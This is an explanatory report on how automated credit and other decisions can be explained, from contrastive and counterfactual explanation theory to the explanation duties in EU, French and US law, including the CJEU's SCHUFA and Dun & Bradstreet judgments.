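# Explaining automated decisions: what the law requires and what contrastive and counterfactual methods can deliver

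## Automated decisions and the kinds of explanation they can be given

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely determines, from data about that person. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers use them to sort job applications, and public authorities use them to award or withhold benefits. People who get a bad result often want to know the reason for it, and many legal systems give them some right to an explanation.

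*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, found no commonly agreed definition of explainability. United States regulators define it as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines it by whether the people affected can understand how the outcome came about. A page of equations could meet the American definition without helping a rejected loan applicant understand the decision.

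### From data to score to decision

Many credit decisions start from a scoring model, a formula that turns facts about an applicant into a number. Its developers search the records of past borrowers for facts that went along with repayment or default. According to *Credit Scores*, a consumer guide from the US Federal Trade Commission, creditors compare a person's bill-paying history, debts and age of accounts with the repayment history of people with similar profiles. The system awards points for each factor, and the total is the person's score.

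The German credit bureau SCHUFA publishes a model of this kind. The bureau holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). SCHUFA builds its new score, which ranges from 100 to 999, from points for twelve criteria. One criterion counts a person's recent activity with current accounts and credit cards, meaning inquiries and transactions over the last twelve months. Someone with none gets the full 117 points and someone with three or more gets the minimum, though SCHUFA counts several within 28 days as one.

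A lender may have used a different score from the published one. SCHUFA has said that about 25 percent of its former industry-score customers use the new score, and it expected about half of all customers to use it by the end of 2026. The bureau also keeps other models, including a separate mortgage score, according to an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported in *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026).

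To turn a score into a decision, the lender also needs a threshold. According to BankersOnline, a trade site for American bank staff, lenders usually make offers to customers with high scores, refuse those with low scores, and weigh the risk case by case for those in between. The threshold depends on how much risk the lender will accept, so one bank can approve an applicant whom another would refuse on the same score.

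An invented lender with a much smaller model makes the steps easy to follow. It computes

Score = 20 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 5 × years in the current job − 10 × number of open loans

and approves anyone who reaches 60. An applicant earns 2,000 euros a month, has spent one year in her job and has one open loan. Her score is 40 + 5 − 10 = 35, and the lender refuses her.

Even though this model is simple and open, "Why was I refused?" has several proper answers. The applicant may be asking for her main shortfalls, the facts that did most to keep her score down. She may want the calculation: the weights, her own figures, the sum and the threshold. Or she may want to know what figures would have led to approval.

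The formula fully specifies the calculation but not her main shortfalls, because a shortfall is a gap between her and somebody else, and the formula does not specify who that is. It could be the average approved applicant or the average applicant. Nor does the formula single out one route to approval, since many combinations of income, years and loans add up to 60 and someone has to choose which to tell her. Laws differ in what they require. United States credit law requires the principal reasons, the few main grounds for a refusal, while the EU's Court of Justice, in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, focused on the procedure actually applied.

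### Why this rather than that

Philosophers noticed the same ambiguity long before it came up with credit models. In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton considers a famine in India. A peasant explains it by the drought, and an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to store enough food. Both can be right, because they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, while the lack of stored food explains why India has one rather than some other country. Lipton calls the alternative that did not happen the foil, and an answer to "why this result rather than that one?" is a contrastive explanation.

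To explain why one event happened rather than another (the foil), the philosopher David Lewis proposed citing any cause of the event that would not have been a cause of the foil. For example, he explained why he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 by citing the invitation from Monash. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain the choice. Lipton instead proposes citing a difference between the two cases, namely a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the foil.

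The rule also applies to lending. Suppose our applicant asks why the bank refused her and approved her neighbour. If the neighbour also has one open loan, the applicant's loan cannot be the explanation, even though it lowered her score by ten points. It could be the explanation if the neighbour has no loans.

Lipton acknowledged that his account did not cover how to handle several differences between two cases, including differences that favor opposite outcomes. A full theory has to cover this, because two cases rarely differ in only one respect. Any two loan applicants are likely to differ in several, with some differences favoring one applicant and some the other.

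Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought this literature to computer scientists. It surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller concluded that people ask contrastive questions, even when they leave the foil unsaid, and expect one or two selected causes rather than the complete set. They also treat explanation as part of a conversation, in which the explainer takes account of what the other person already believes. He also found that statistical generalisations tend to leave people unsatisfied unless an underlying cause comes with them. This is a problem for credit scoring, which relies on generalisations such as "people with several recent card inquiries default more often".

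When a person doesn't state the foil, the explainer has to guess it. Miller reports a classification by Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber that shows how widely the guesses can differ. A person may contrast two properties of one thing (why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me?), two things (why me and not my neighbour?) or two times (why now, when it lent to me last year?). One consumer quoted by vzbv had a question of the third kind. His score had gone up under SCHUFA's old system and, by his account, crashed a day later under the new one. An accurate breakdown of his points on the twelve criteria would not answer his question, because the model had changed overnight.

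Not everyone accepts that explanation is always contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some questions concern a plain fact, have no foil, and call for a causal account with no gaps. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben also doubts the general claim, and thinks older theories of explanation can handle contrasts anyway. These objections seem to matter little for most refused applicants, who hoped for a different result and so have a foil in mind. They matter more for someone who wants to check the lender's arithmetic, because she needs the whole calculation and not only the factors that made the difference.

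### The forms an answer can take

A counterfactual explanation states how the input data would have had to differ for the system to give another result. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a lender turned you down because your income was £30,000 but would have given you the loan if it had been £45,000. Under their definition, the values of some variables change while all the others stay constant, and the smallest change that produces the other result is preferred. Anyone who can find out what the model returns for different inputs can give such an explanation without understanding how the model works inside.

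Writers often use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" interchangeably. *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods* defines a contrastive explanation as one that tells why the output was not a different one, and a counterfactual explanation as one that tells how the output could be changed. Miller attributes the confusion to the word "counterfactual", which can refer to an outcome that did not happen or to an absent cause. In the loan example, approval is the outcome that did not happen and the higher income is the absent cause. Every counterfactual explanation therefore has a foil, but a contrastive explanation may only point out that the neighbour earns more, without stating how much more the applicant would have needed to earn.

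Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a decision usually has many counterfactuals and that the smallest change is not always the most useful. Some variables are hard or impossible for a person to change. They suggest giving several different counterfactuals but leave open how to choose them.

Feature attribution instead produces a list of numbers saying how much each input contributed to the result, measured against some reference. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the difficulty of choosing that reference as "compared to what?" A program can measure how much a word matters to a document's classification by setting the count of that word to zero. But a loan model may accept only valid salaries, so the program has to compare the applicant's salary with another one, and it is unclear which. The real or average case used for the comparison is called the reference applicant. Choosing a different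 one changes the numbers in the explanation but not the decision.

A step-by-step rationale describes the stages by which the data led to the decision. For our applicant, it would list the three figures, the points for each, their sum and the comparison with 60. Earlier rule-based expert systems could produce something similar because people had written their rules. Wachter and colleagues cite one that recommended a tax cut, explaining that the preconditions were high inflation and trade deficits and that both were present. Language models now write fluent rationales, including for their own outputs, but fluency is no evidence that the stages described are the ones that produced the decision.

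### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanation

The invented lender's formula is an interpretable model, one simple enough that people can read its rules or weights as the explanation. Anyone can see that an open loan subtracts ten points. SCHUFA's published score works much the same way. Other models contain millions of interdependent values, and no one can read a reason from them. Their operators use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method computes an explanation afterwards, usually by querying the model with altered inputs and observing the outputs.

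Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that much post-hoc work consists of building simple approximations of complicated models. They compare these approximations to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know where Newton's laws stop working, but a loan applicant who receives an approximation of a credit model doesn't know where it fails, and may mistake it for a description of the model itself.

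An example adapted from Miller shows how a single number per input can mislead. Suppose you believe a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. Learning that it has three wings would not change your mind, since a bee can lose a wing, but learning that it has two might, because then it could be a fly. No single weight for "wings" describes this. The invented lender's formula avoids the problem because each extra thousand euros of monthly income adds 20 points, whatever the other inputs are.

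Any post-hoc explanation is therefore worth checking for faithfulness and stability. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what produced the decision. Stability is whether the same or nearly the same case gets the same explanation each time. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy and instability among the known weaknesses of current techniques. *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, calls on policymakers to distinguish explanation built into a model from explanation added afterwards, especially where the stakes are high. An interpretable model's full formula is automatically a faithful explanation, provided the lender really used it, but a shortened version still needs checking.

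### Recourse, contestation and justification

People also want explanations for different purposes. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. The complaints vzbv analysed, from people who sought advice between March and May 2026, contain good examples. Advisers found these cases especially striking, so they can't be used to estimate how common any problem is.

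Recourse means steps a person can take to get a better decision in future. A consumer in Saxony complained that he could not tell which factors had lowered his rating or how he could improve it. Counterfactual explanations describe changes in data, which people can make only by changing their lives, so these explanations suit recourse less well than they seem to. If our applicant moves to a better-paid job, her income rises and her years in the current job drop to zero. This move cannot produce a counterfactual in which her income rises and everything else stays constant.

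Contestation means challenging a past decision so that someone reviews or reverses it. To do this, a person needs to know what data the system used and where the data came from. A man in Lower Saxony disputed SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address. He said the bureau would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of registration, and that it did not tell him the source of the data. Advice about future applications can even hinder a challenge. Suppose our applicant had already repaid her loan and the record was out of date. A letter telling her what salary would have been enough would describe the model accurately but distract her from the mistake.

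Justifying a decision means showing that it was permitted and well founded under the relevant rules, which takes more than explaining how the system computed it. A consumer in Hesse asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" He already knew that housing affected the score and wanted to know why it should. An example from Wachter and colleagues, which they use for another purpose, shows the difference. Someone might consider a person more trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The counterfactual "if she were not a Capricorn, he would trust her less" explains his belief without supporting it.

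The organisation giving the explanation may also have its own aims. Miller notes that when the goal is to win trust, a persuasive explanation could in some cases matter more than the true cause. Mittelstadt and colleagues treat this as a danger, because an explainer can choose an explanation that discourages people from challenging a decision, for example by naming an acceptable factor, such as a postcode, that stands in for a legally protected one. The explanation need not be false, since a lender with several true counterfactuals can send the applicant the one least likely to make her complain.

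## What European law requires: statutes and judgments

The main European law on automated decisions is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied throughout the EU since May 2018. Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is a controller. A lender that scores applicants is a controller, so the GDPR limits its freedom to pick whichever true explanation is least likely to make an applicant complain. For years it was unclear how strict that limit was, but two credit-scoring judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have settled part of the question. Legislators have also added narrower rights for borrowers, platform workers and people affected by certain AI systems.

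### The GDPR's provisions

Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller may make such a decision only when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. For contracts and consent, Article 22(3) requires that the person can at least have a human intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision, but it does not include an explanation among these minimum safeguards.

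The articles on information cover explanations less directly. Article 13 covers data that a controller collects from the person, Article 14 covers data obtained elsewhere, and Article 15 covers people's requests to know what a controller holds on them. For decisions under Article 22, all three require the controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Article 12 requires this information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

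The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71, which is part of its preamble. The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that needs safeguards. Its list of safeguards is longer than the one in Article 22(3) and includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Courts use recitals to interpret EU laws, but a recital cannot create a binding duty on its own.

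### The dispute over a right to explanation

This mismatch between the preamble and the articles started a long academic dispute. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied the next year in a paper whose title stated that no such right exists in the GDPR. They pointed out that the reference to an explanation is in a recital and that Article 22(3) omits it. In their view Articles 13 and 14 did not create the right either, because controllers must provide the information those articles require when they collect the data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, so they read it as covering how a system works in general, not why it reached a particular result.

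Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that anyone can cleanly separate explaining a system from explaining a decision.

The formula used by the invented lender in the previous section is general information about the system, but anyone who has it and the applicant's three figures can work out that she scored 35 and how. General information is easier to separate from an explanation of one decision when a model has millions of interdependent values, because an applicant would learn little about her own refusal from a general description. These are also the models for which people most need a right to explanation.

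### When a score counts as a decision

Credit bureaus had a simpler defence, that they only supplied a number and somebody else made the decision. The CJEU rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. The case was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a commentary published on the legal blog Verfassungsblog.

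A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse sided with SCHUFA in 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision.

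The CJEU examined the three conditions of Article 22. First, there must be a decision, a word the court read broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Third, the decision must affect the person significantly. The court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. The court therefore held that calculating a score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

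The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ information about the logic involved, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might owe her that information but would generally not have it. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty on SCHUFA, which knows how the score is calculated.

The ruling also limits when a bureau may produce such scores at all. Article 22 is a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not the person invokes it, so the bureau needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law supplied one, because the German provision on scoring regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

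A lender that really weighs the score against payslips, savings and a loan officer's judgment may still fall outside the ruling, since it does not draw strongly on the score. The ruling also divides the explanation of a refusal between two organisations, because the bureau knows how it calculated the score and the bank knows where it set the threshold. A bureau could tell an applicant how many points she lost for two recent card inquiries, but she would still not know whether the bank would have lent to her without them.

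### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: a ten-euro contract

The SCHUFA judgment established who owes the information but not what it must contain. That question came up in a dispute over a mobile phone contract, which led to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A customer known as CK wanted to take out or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator refused because a credit bureau, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had judged her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The bureau went to court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

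In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the bureau. The bureau had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in calculating her score, and the court found that this did not enable her to understand how the bureau had arrived at its prediction. Even if the weighting was equal, knowing that would not tell her which value she got for any factor, or why her total was too low.

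The 2019 decision became final, but CK still received nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, considered that the bureau had already done enough. CK challenged this before the Administrative Court in Vienna. The court noticed that her credit standing was very good according to the information the bureau had given her, including her score, yet the assessment behind the refusal was that she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month (paragraph 27 of the CJEU's judgment). At least one of the two could not be an accurate account of how the operator came to refuse her.

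### The expert's list

The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the bureau had to hand over. Paragraph 24 lists the expert's minimum:

- the personal data about CK that went into the factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the specific value that CK received for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

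The last item matters for any model that awards points in bands. Under SCHUFA's published score, for example, someone with five recent inquiries who knows only her own points can't tell that four would have made no difference.

The expert also wanted the bureau to give CK a list of scores produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what she was told (paragraph 25). If the formula did not reproduce those scores, it would be the wrong one. This check would probably involve other people's data, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU how to protect that data.

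In its questions to the CJEU, the court added items of its own, including the origin of the parameters and the influence of each one on the rating, which is roughly what a feature attribution measures. If the CJEU had accepted the whole list, EU law would now require something close to a full reconstruction of every score.

### The procedure "actually applied"

The CJEU adopted neither list. It began with the words "meaningful information about the logic involved" and compared the GDPR's language versions. Some, such as the Dutch, require the information to be useful, while others emphasize its relevance or importance. The Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic". The court treated these meanings as complementary and concluded that the phrase covers all relevant information on the procedure and principles by which a system uses personal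 data to reach a result (paragraphs 40 to 43).

The court then considered the purpose of the right. It reasoned that a person who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively use the rights in Article 22(3) to express a view on it or contest it (paragraphs 55 and 56). In paragraph 57 the judges used recital 71 to interpret Article 15, which is binding, and found that the article gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. This largely ended the academic dispute over whether the right exists, whether it covers individual results and what its legal basis is.

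Under paragraph 58, the controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using the person's data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. Paragraph 61 repeats the phrase and adds that the person must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used. The controller must explain the operations however complex they are.

The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness, although the court did not use that term. A plausible explanation of the result is not enough if the system worked differently. Under paragraph 65, if CK's real assessment differed from the "equal weighting" result that the bureau had reported to her, the bureau had to explain the difference and describe how it obtained the real assessment.

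This raises a problem for post-hoc explanation, because an approximation of a credit model is not the procedure that the lender applied. The CJEU did not specify how close an approximation has to be, or give the person a direct way to test the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for CK to check its accuracy. The CJEU replied that she could check her personal data under the general right of access (paragraph 63), but it did not endorse the expert's list of comparison scores. Someone who suspects that an explanation is false can go to the supervisory authority or to court, as CK did.

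In paragraph 59, the court holds that a controller does not satisfy the duty merely by communicating a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the decision in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. That reason concerns what people can understand, so formulas can still be relevant. The invented lender's formula has only three terms, and sending it with the applicant's figures and a sentence of explanation would probably satisfy the court. For a longer calculation, the controller has to decide what to leave out of a step-by-step rationale without misdescribing the procedure.

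### What paragraph 62 permits

Paragraph 62 bears most directly on counterfactual explanations. The CJEU wrote that, for profiling like that of CK, the Vienna court "could, inter alia," regard it as sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her the extent to which a variation in her data would have produced a different result.

Paragraph 62 permits counterfactual information but does not require it. "Could" leaves the assessment to the national court, and "inter alia" means that other forms of explanation may also be sufficient. A controller can therefore explain its procedure in another way, provided the explanation is accurate and clear. A refused applicant cannot rely on paragraph 62 to demand to know what would have changed the result.

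It is less clear whether a counterfactual is enough by itself. The invented lender could truthfully tell its applicant that it would have approved her with a monthly income of 3,250 euros (65 + 5 − 10 = 60). But she would not learn from this that the lender also counted her years in the job and her open loan, and under paragraph 61 she has to be able to understand which of her data it used.

One way to reconcile the two paragraphs is to read paragraph 62 as a rule about form. A controller may then describe its procedure through variations, as long as they cover the data that mattered. The lender could write that an income of 3,250 euros, or six years in her current job, would have been enough, and that repaying the loan alone would have raised her score only to 45. This explanation covers all three inputs and gives her a fair idea of their weight. On a more lenient reading, the single sentence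 about income would be enough, because the judges did not require anything more. The stricter reading fits the rest of the judgment better, but the court did not state it explicitly.

Paragraph 62 also contains no rule for choosing among variations, such as Wachter and colleagues' preference for the smallest change. The requirement to provide relevant information in a form that helps the person contest the decision should exclude the most evasive choices. A lender that knows a disputed loan record made the difference would struggle to justify a letter that mentions only salary. But when several variations are equally relevant, the controller initially decides which ones to tell the applicant about.

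### Trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both withheld details, citing trade secrecy. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights in a credit model can easily meet that definition.

Under the CJEU's ruling, a controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court (paragraphs 74 and 76). The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the person may see all or only part of it.

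An Austrian law denied people access to their data, as a rule, where access would compromise a business or trade secret. Paragraph 75 rules this out, because a member state may not fix in advance the outcome of a balancing exercise that EU law requires case by case. This is consistent with recital 63 of the GDPR, under which secrecy can restrict what a controller discloses but cannot justify refusing all information.

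A company therefore can't end the dispute by invoking secrecy, but it can prolong it. CK had a court decision in her favour in October 2019, but the CJEU didn't give its judgment until February 2025, and that judgment sent the case back to Vienna.

### Borrowers

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives borrowers a second basis for demanding an explanation. The directive binds the member states, which have to write it into national law. They had to adopt their rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a blog on financial regulation.

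In the final text published by the Council of the EU, Article 18(8) applies where a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This condition is much easier to meet than the GDPR's requirement that a decision be based "solely" on automated processing. Article 18(8) applies even if a loan officer looks at a score, considers the rest of the file and makes up her own mind, a case that Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover.

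The borrower can then request human intervention, which under the directive includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, an opportunity to express her view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. To explain those effects, the lender has to say how it used the score, which a bureau's explanation of the score can leave out.

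The creditor owes this explanation. The CJEU observed in the SCHUFA case that lenders generally do not know how an outside bureau calculates its scores. A bank that relies on these scores will therefore presumably need more information from the bureau. A borrower may also use both laws, asking the bureau about the score and the bank about the refusal.

Creditors must provide some information without being asked. Under Article 18(9), a creditor that rejects an application must inform the consumer without delay. If the assessment used automated processing, the creditor must also tell her this, along with her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. If the creditor refused her after consulting a credit database, Article 19(6) requires it to disclose the result of that consultation, identify the database and name the categories of data it took into account. If a category is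 "payment arrears", for example, she knows where to look for a mistake but not which entry is wrong.

The directive would not have helped CK, because its definition of a credit agreement excludes continuing services that a consumer pays for in instalments, which would ordinarily include a phone contract. The directive also excludes most loans above 100,000 euros.

### Platform workers

People who find work through apps face automated decisions more often than most borrowers do. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, notes in its *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024) that these workers often don't know which of their data the algorithms use or how their behaviour affects the decisions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), on platform work, addresses this. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's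 *Directive 2024/2831* (2024).

Article 11 of the directive covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports. Workers can get an oral or written explanation, and the platform must provide a contact person to discuss the facts and reasons behind the decision with them. For serious measures, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the measure takes effect. Workers can also ask for a review. The platform then has two weeks to reply in writing, according to National Law Review, a legal news site.

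A statement of reasons differs from an account of the logic involved. A courier who receives one should learn that the platform suspended her for repeated cancellations, for example, but not necessarily how many points she lost for each one. The reasons may well be more useful for contesting the suspension, since she can answer them directly, for example by saying that the cancellations did not happen or that the restaurant was closed. She can also ask the contact person follow-up questions, which fits Miller's finding that people treat explanation as part of a conversation.

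The directive's exception to these duties covers platform workers who count as business users under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms. That includes many self-employed workers, but not necessarily all of them. National Law Review instead describes the duties as not applying to independent contractors.

### French public authorities

None of the EU texts expressly requires weights. French law does, for decisions by public authorities. Under France's Code of Relations between the Public and the Administration, an authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm has to mention this in the decision. If the person asks, it must tell her, in an intelligible form:

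- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- which data it processed and where they came from;
- the parameters and, where there are any, their weights, as applied to her situation;
- the operations that the system carried out.

If a French authority used the invented formula to award a housing benefit, a refused applicant could ask for the weights of 20, 5 and 10, her own three figures, the sum and the comparison with 60. This is close to what the Vienna expert wanted for CK. She could also ask for the sources of the data, which would help anyone who suspects an error, such as the man in Lower Saxony who could not find out where SCHUFA got its record of his address. The duty also applies when an official makes the final decision with the algorithm's help.

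France also treats secrecy differently from the Austrian case, in which secrecy could limit the explanation. The code protects legally recognised secrets, but in 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, ruled that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without breaching such a secret. The Council also barred authorities from relying solely on systems that can revise their own rules without human control and validation.

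The French list suits scoring formulas and rule-based benefit calculations. It is harder to apply to a model with millions of parameters, because the recipient would not understand a list of them all. The authority must give the information in an intelligible form, so it has to summarise and, like a private lender under the GDPR, choose what to leave out.

### High-risk AI systems

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a 2024 regulation, gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation using the AI system. It covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, sort job applications or help decide who gets public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health,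 safety or fundamental rights.

Such a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". When a human made the final decision, the first explanation lets her find out whether that official or loan officer followed the system's output or used it as one consideration among several. The second resembles a short list of reasons. Article 86 does not mention logic, weights or what would have changed the result.

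The right applies only as far as other EU law does not already provide it, so its main use will be in cases that the GDPR does not cover because a human took part in the decision. It may not cover simple models, since the AI Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules written entirely by people. The invented lender's formula would probably be excluded for that reason, although the GDPR would still apply.

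Consumer groups have complained that such a short article leaves too much open. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, asked for official guidelines requiring deployers to give explanations without being asked. It also asked for a clear two-step process in which a person who gets no proper explanation can then file a complaint.

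### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. Legislators separated the part on AI and passed it first, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It came into force at the end of July 2026, days before most of the rules on high-risk systems were due to apply.

The new law postpones those rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

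Article 86 is unchanged, because the amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95. The postponement covers only three sections of a different chapter, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 applies to Article 86. This suggests that people affected by high-risk systems already have a right to an explanation.

The right may not yet apply to many systems. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a deployer can argue that no Annex III system is high-risk before December 2027. Article 111(2), as amended, also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the postponed rules apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts them from almost the whole AI Act, including Article 86. On that reading, a bank that has used the same credit model since 2025 could keep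 using it after 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

However, the new law arguably does not delay Article 86. Its preamble discusses the exemption in terms of certifying and selling systems and does not mention the rights of affected people, and legislators could easily have delayed the article if they had wanted to. Even if that is right, the law postpones two duties that support Article 86. Providers must give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output, and deployers must tell people that they are using a high-risk system on them. Someone who doesn't know that an AI system was involved is unlikely to ask about its role.

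Legislators have not yet passed the part of the package that would amend the GDPR. It was still under negotiation after the July publication, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. The Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 to list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, in place of a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would also clarify that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for controllers to rely on the contract exception, but the safeguards in Article 22(3) would remain.

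### The duties compared

| Law | Trigger | Who must explain | Form required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 with Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | The controller; for an outside score, the bureau that calculated it | A concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied and of the personal data used; a court may accept information on what variation in the data would have changed the result |
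| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, if the consumer asks | The creditor | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A decision that an automated system takes or supports | The platform | An oral or written explanation and access to a contact person; written reasons for serious measures |
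| French code on public administration | An individual decision that an authority bases on an algorithm, if the person asks | The public authority | An intelligible statement of the algorithm's contribution, the data and their sources, the parameters and weights applied, and the operations |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk system in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

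## What the law requires in the United States and other countries

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required lenders in the United States to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, four decades before the GDPR applied. The act bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals, and it wanted refused applicants to learn where they fell short.

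A lender has the same duty to give reasons whether a model, a loan officer or both turned the applicant down.

### Specific principal reasons

Regulation B, which implements the act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses her, it must either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

The regulation's text, as BankersOnline reproduces it, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. Citing the lender's internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The invented lender from the earlier sections therefore cannot write only "you scored 35 and needed 60", which is true but leaves out what kept the applicant's score down.

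The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This is a requirement of faithfulness, like the CJEU's phrase "actually applied", but it covers only the main factors, not the whole procedure.

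A notice can still be very short. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must also name a factor that counted against her even if its connection with creditworthiness may be unclear to her, and the commentary's example is "age of automobile". Regulation B entitles her to that reason but not to a justification for why her car should matter, which is what the consumer in Hesse wanted to know about his flat.

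The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with human judgment. If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the factors scored. If she passes the scoring but a loan officer refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score falls in a grey band that leads to neither approval nor rejection, and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages.

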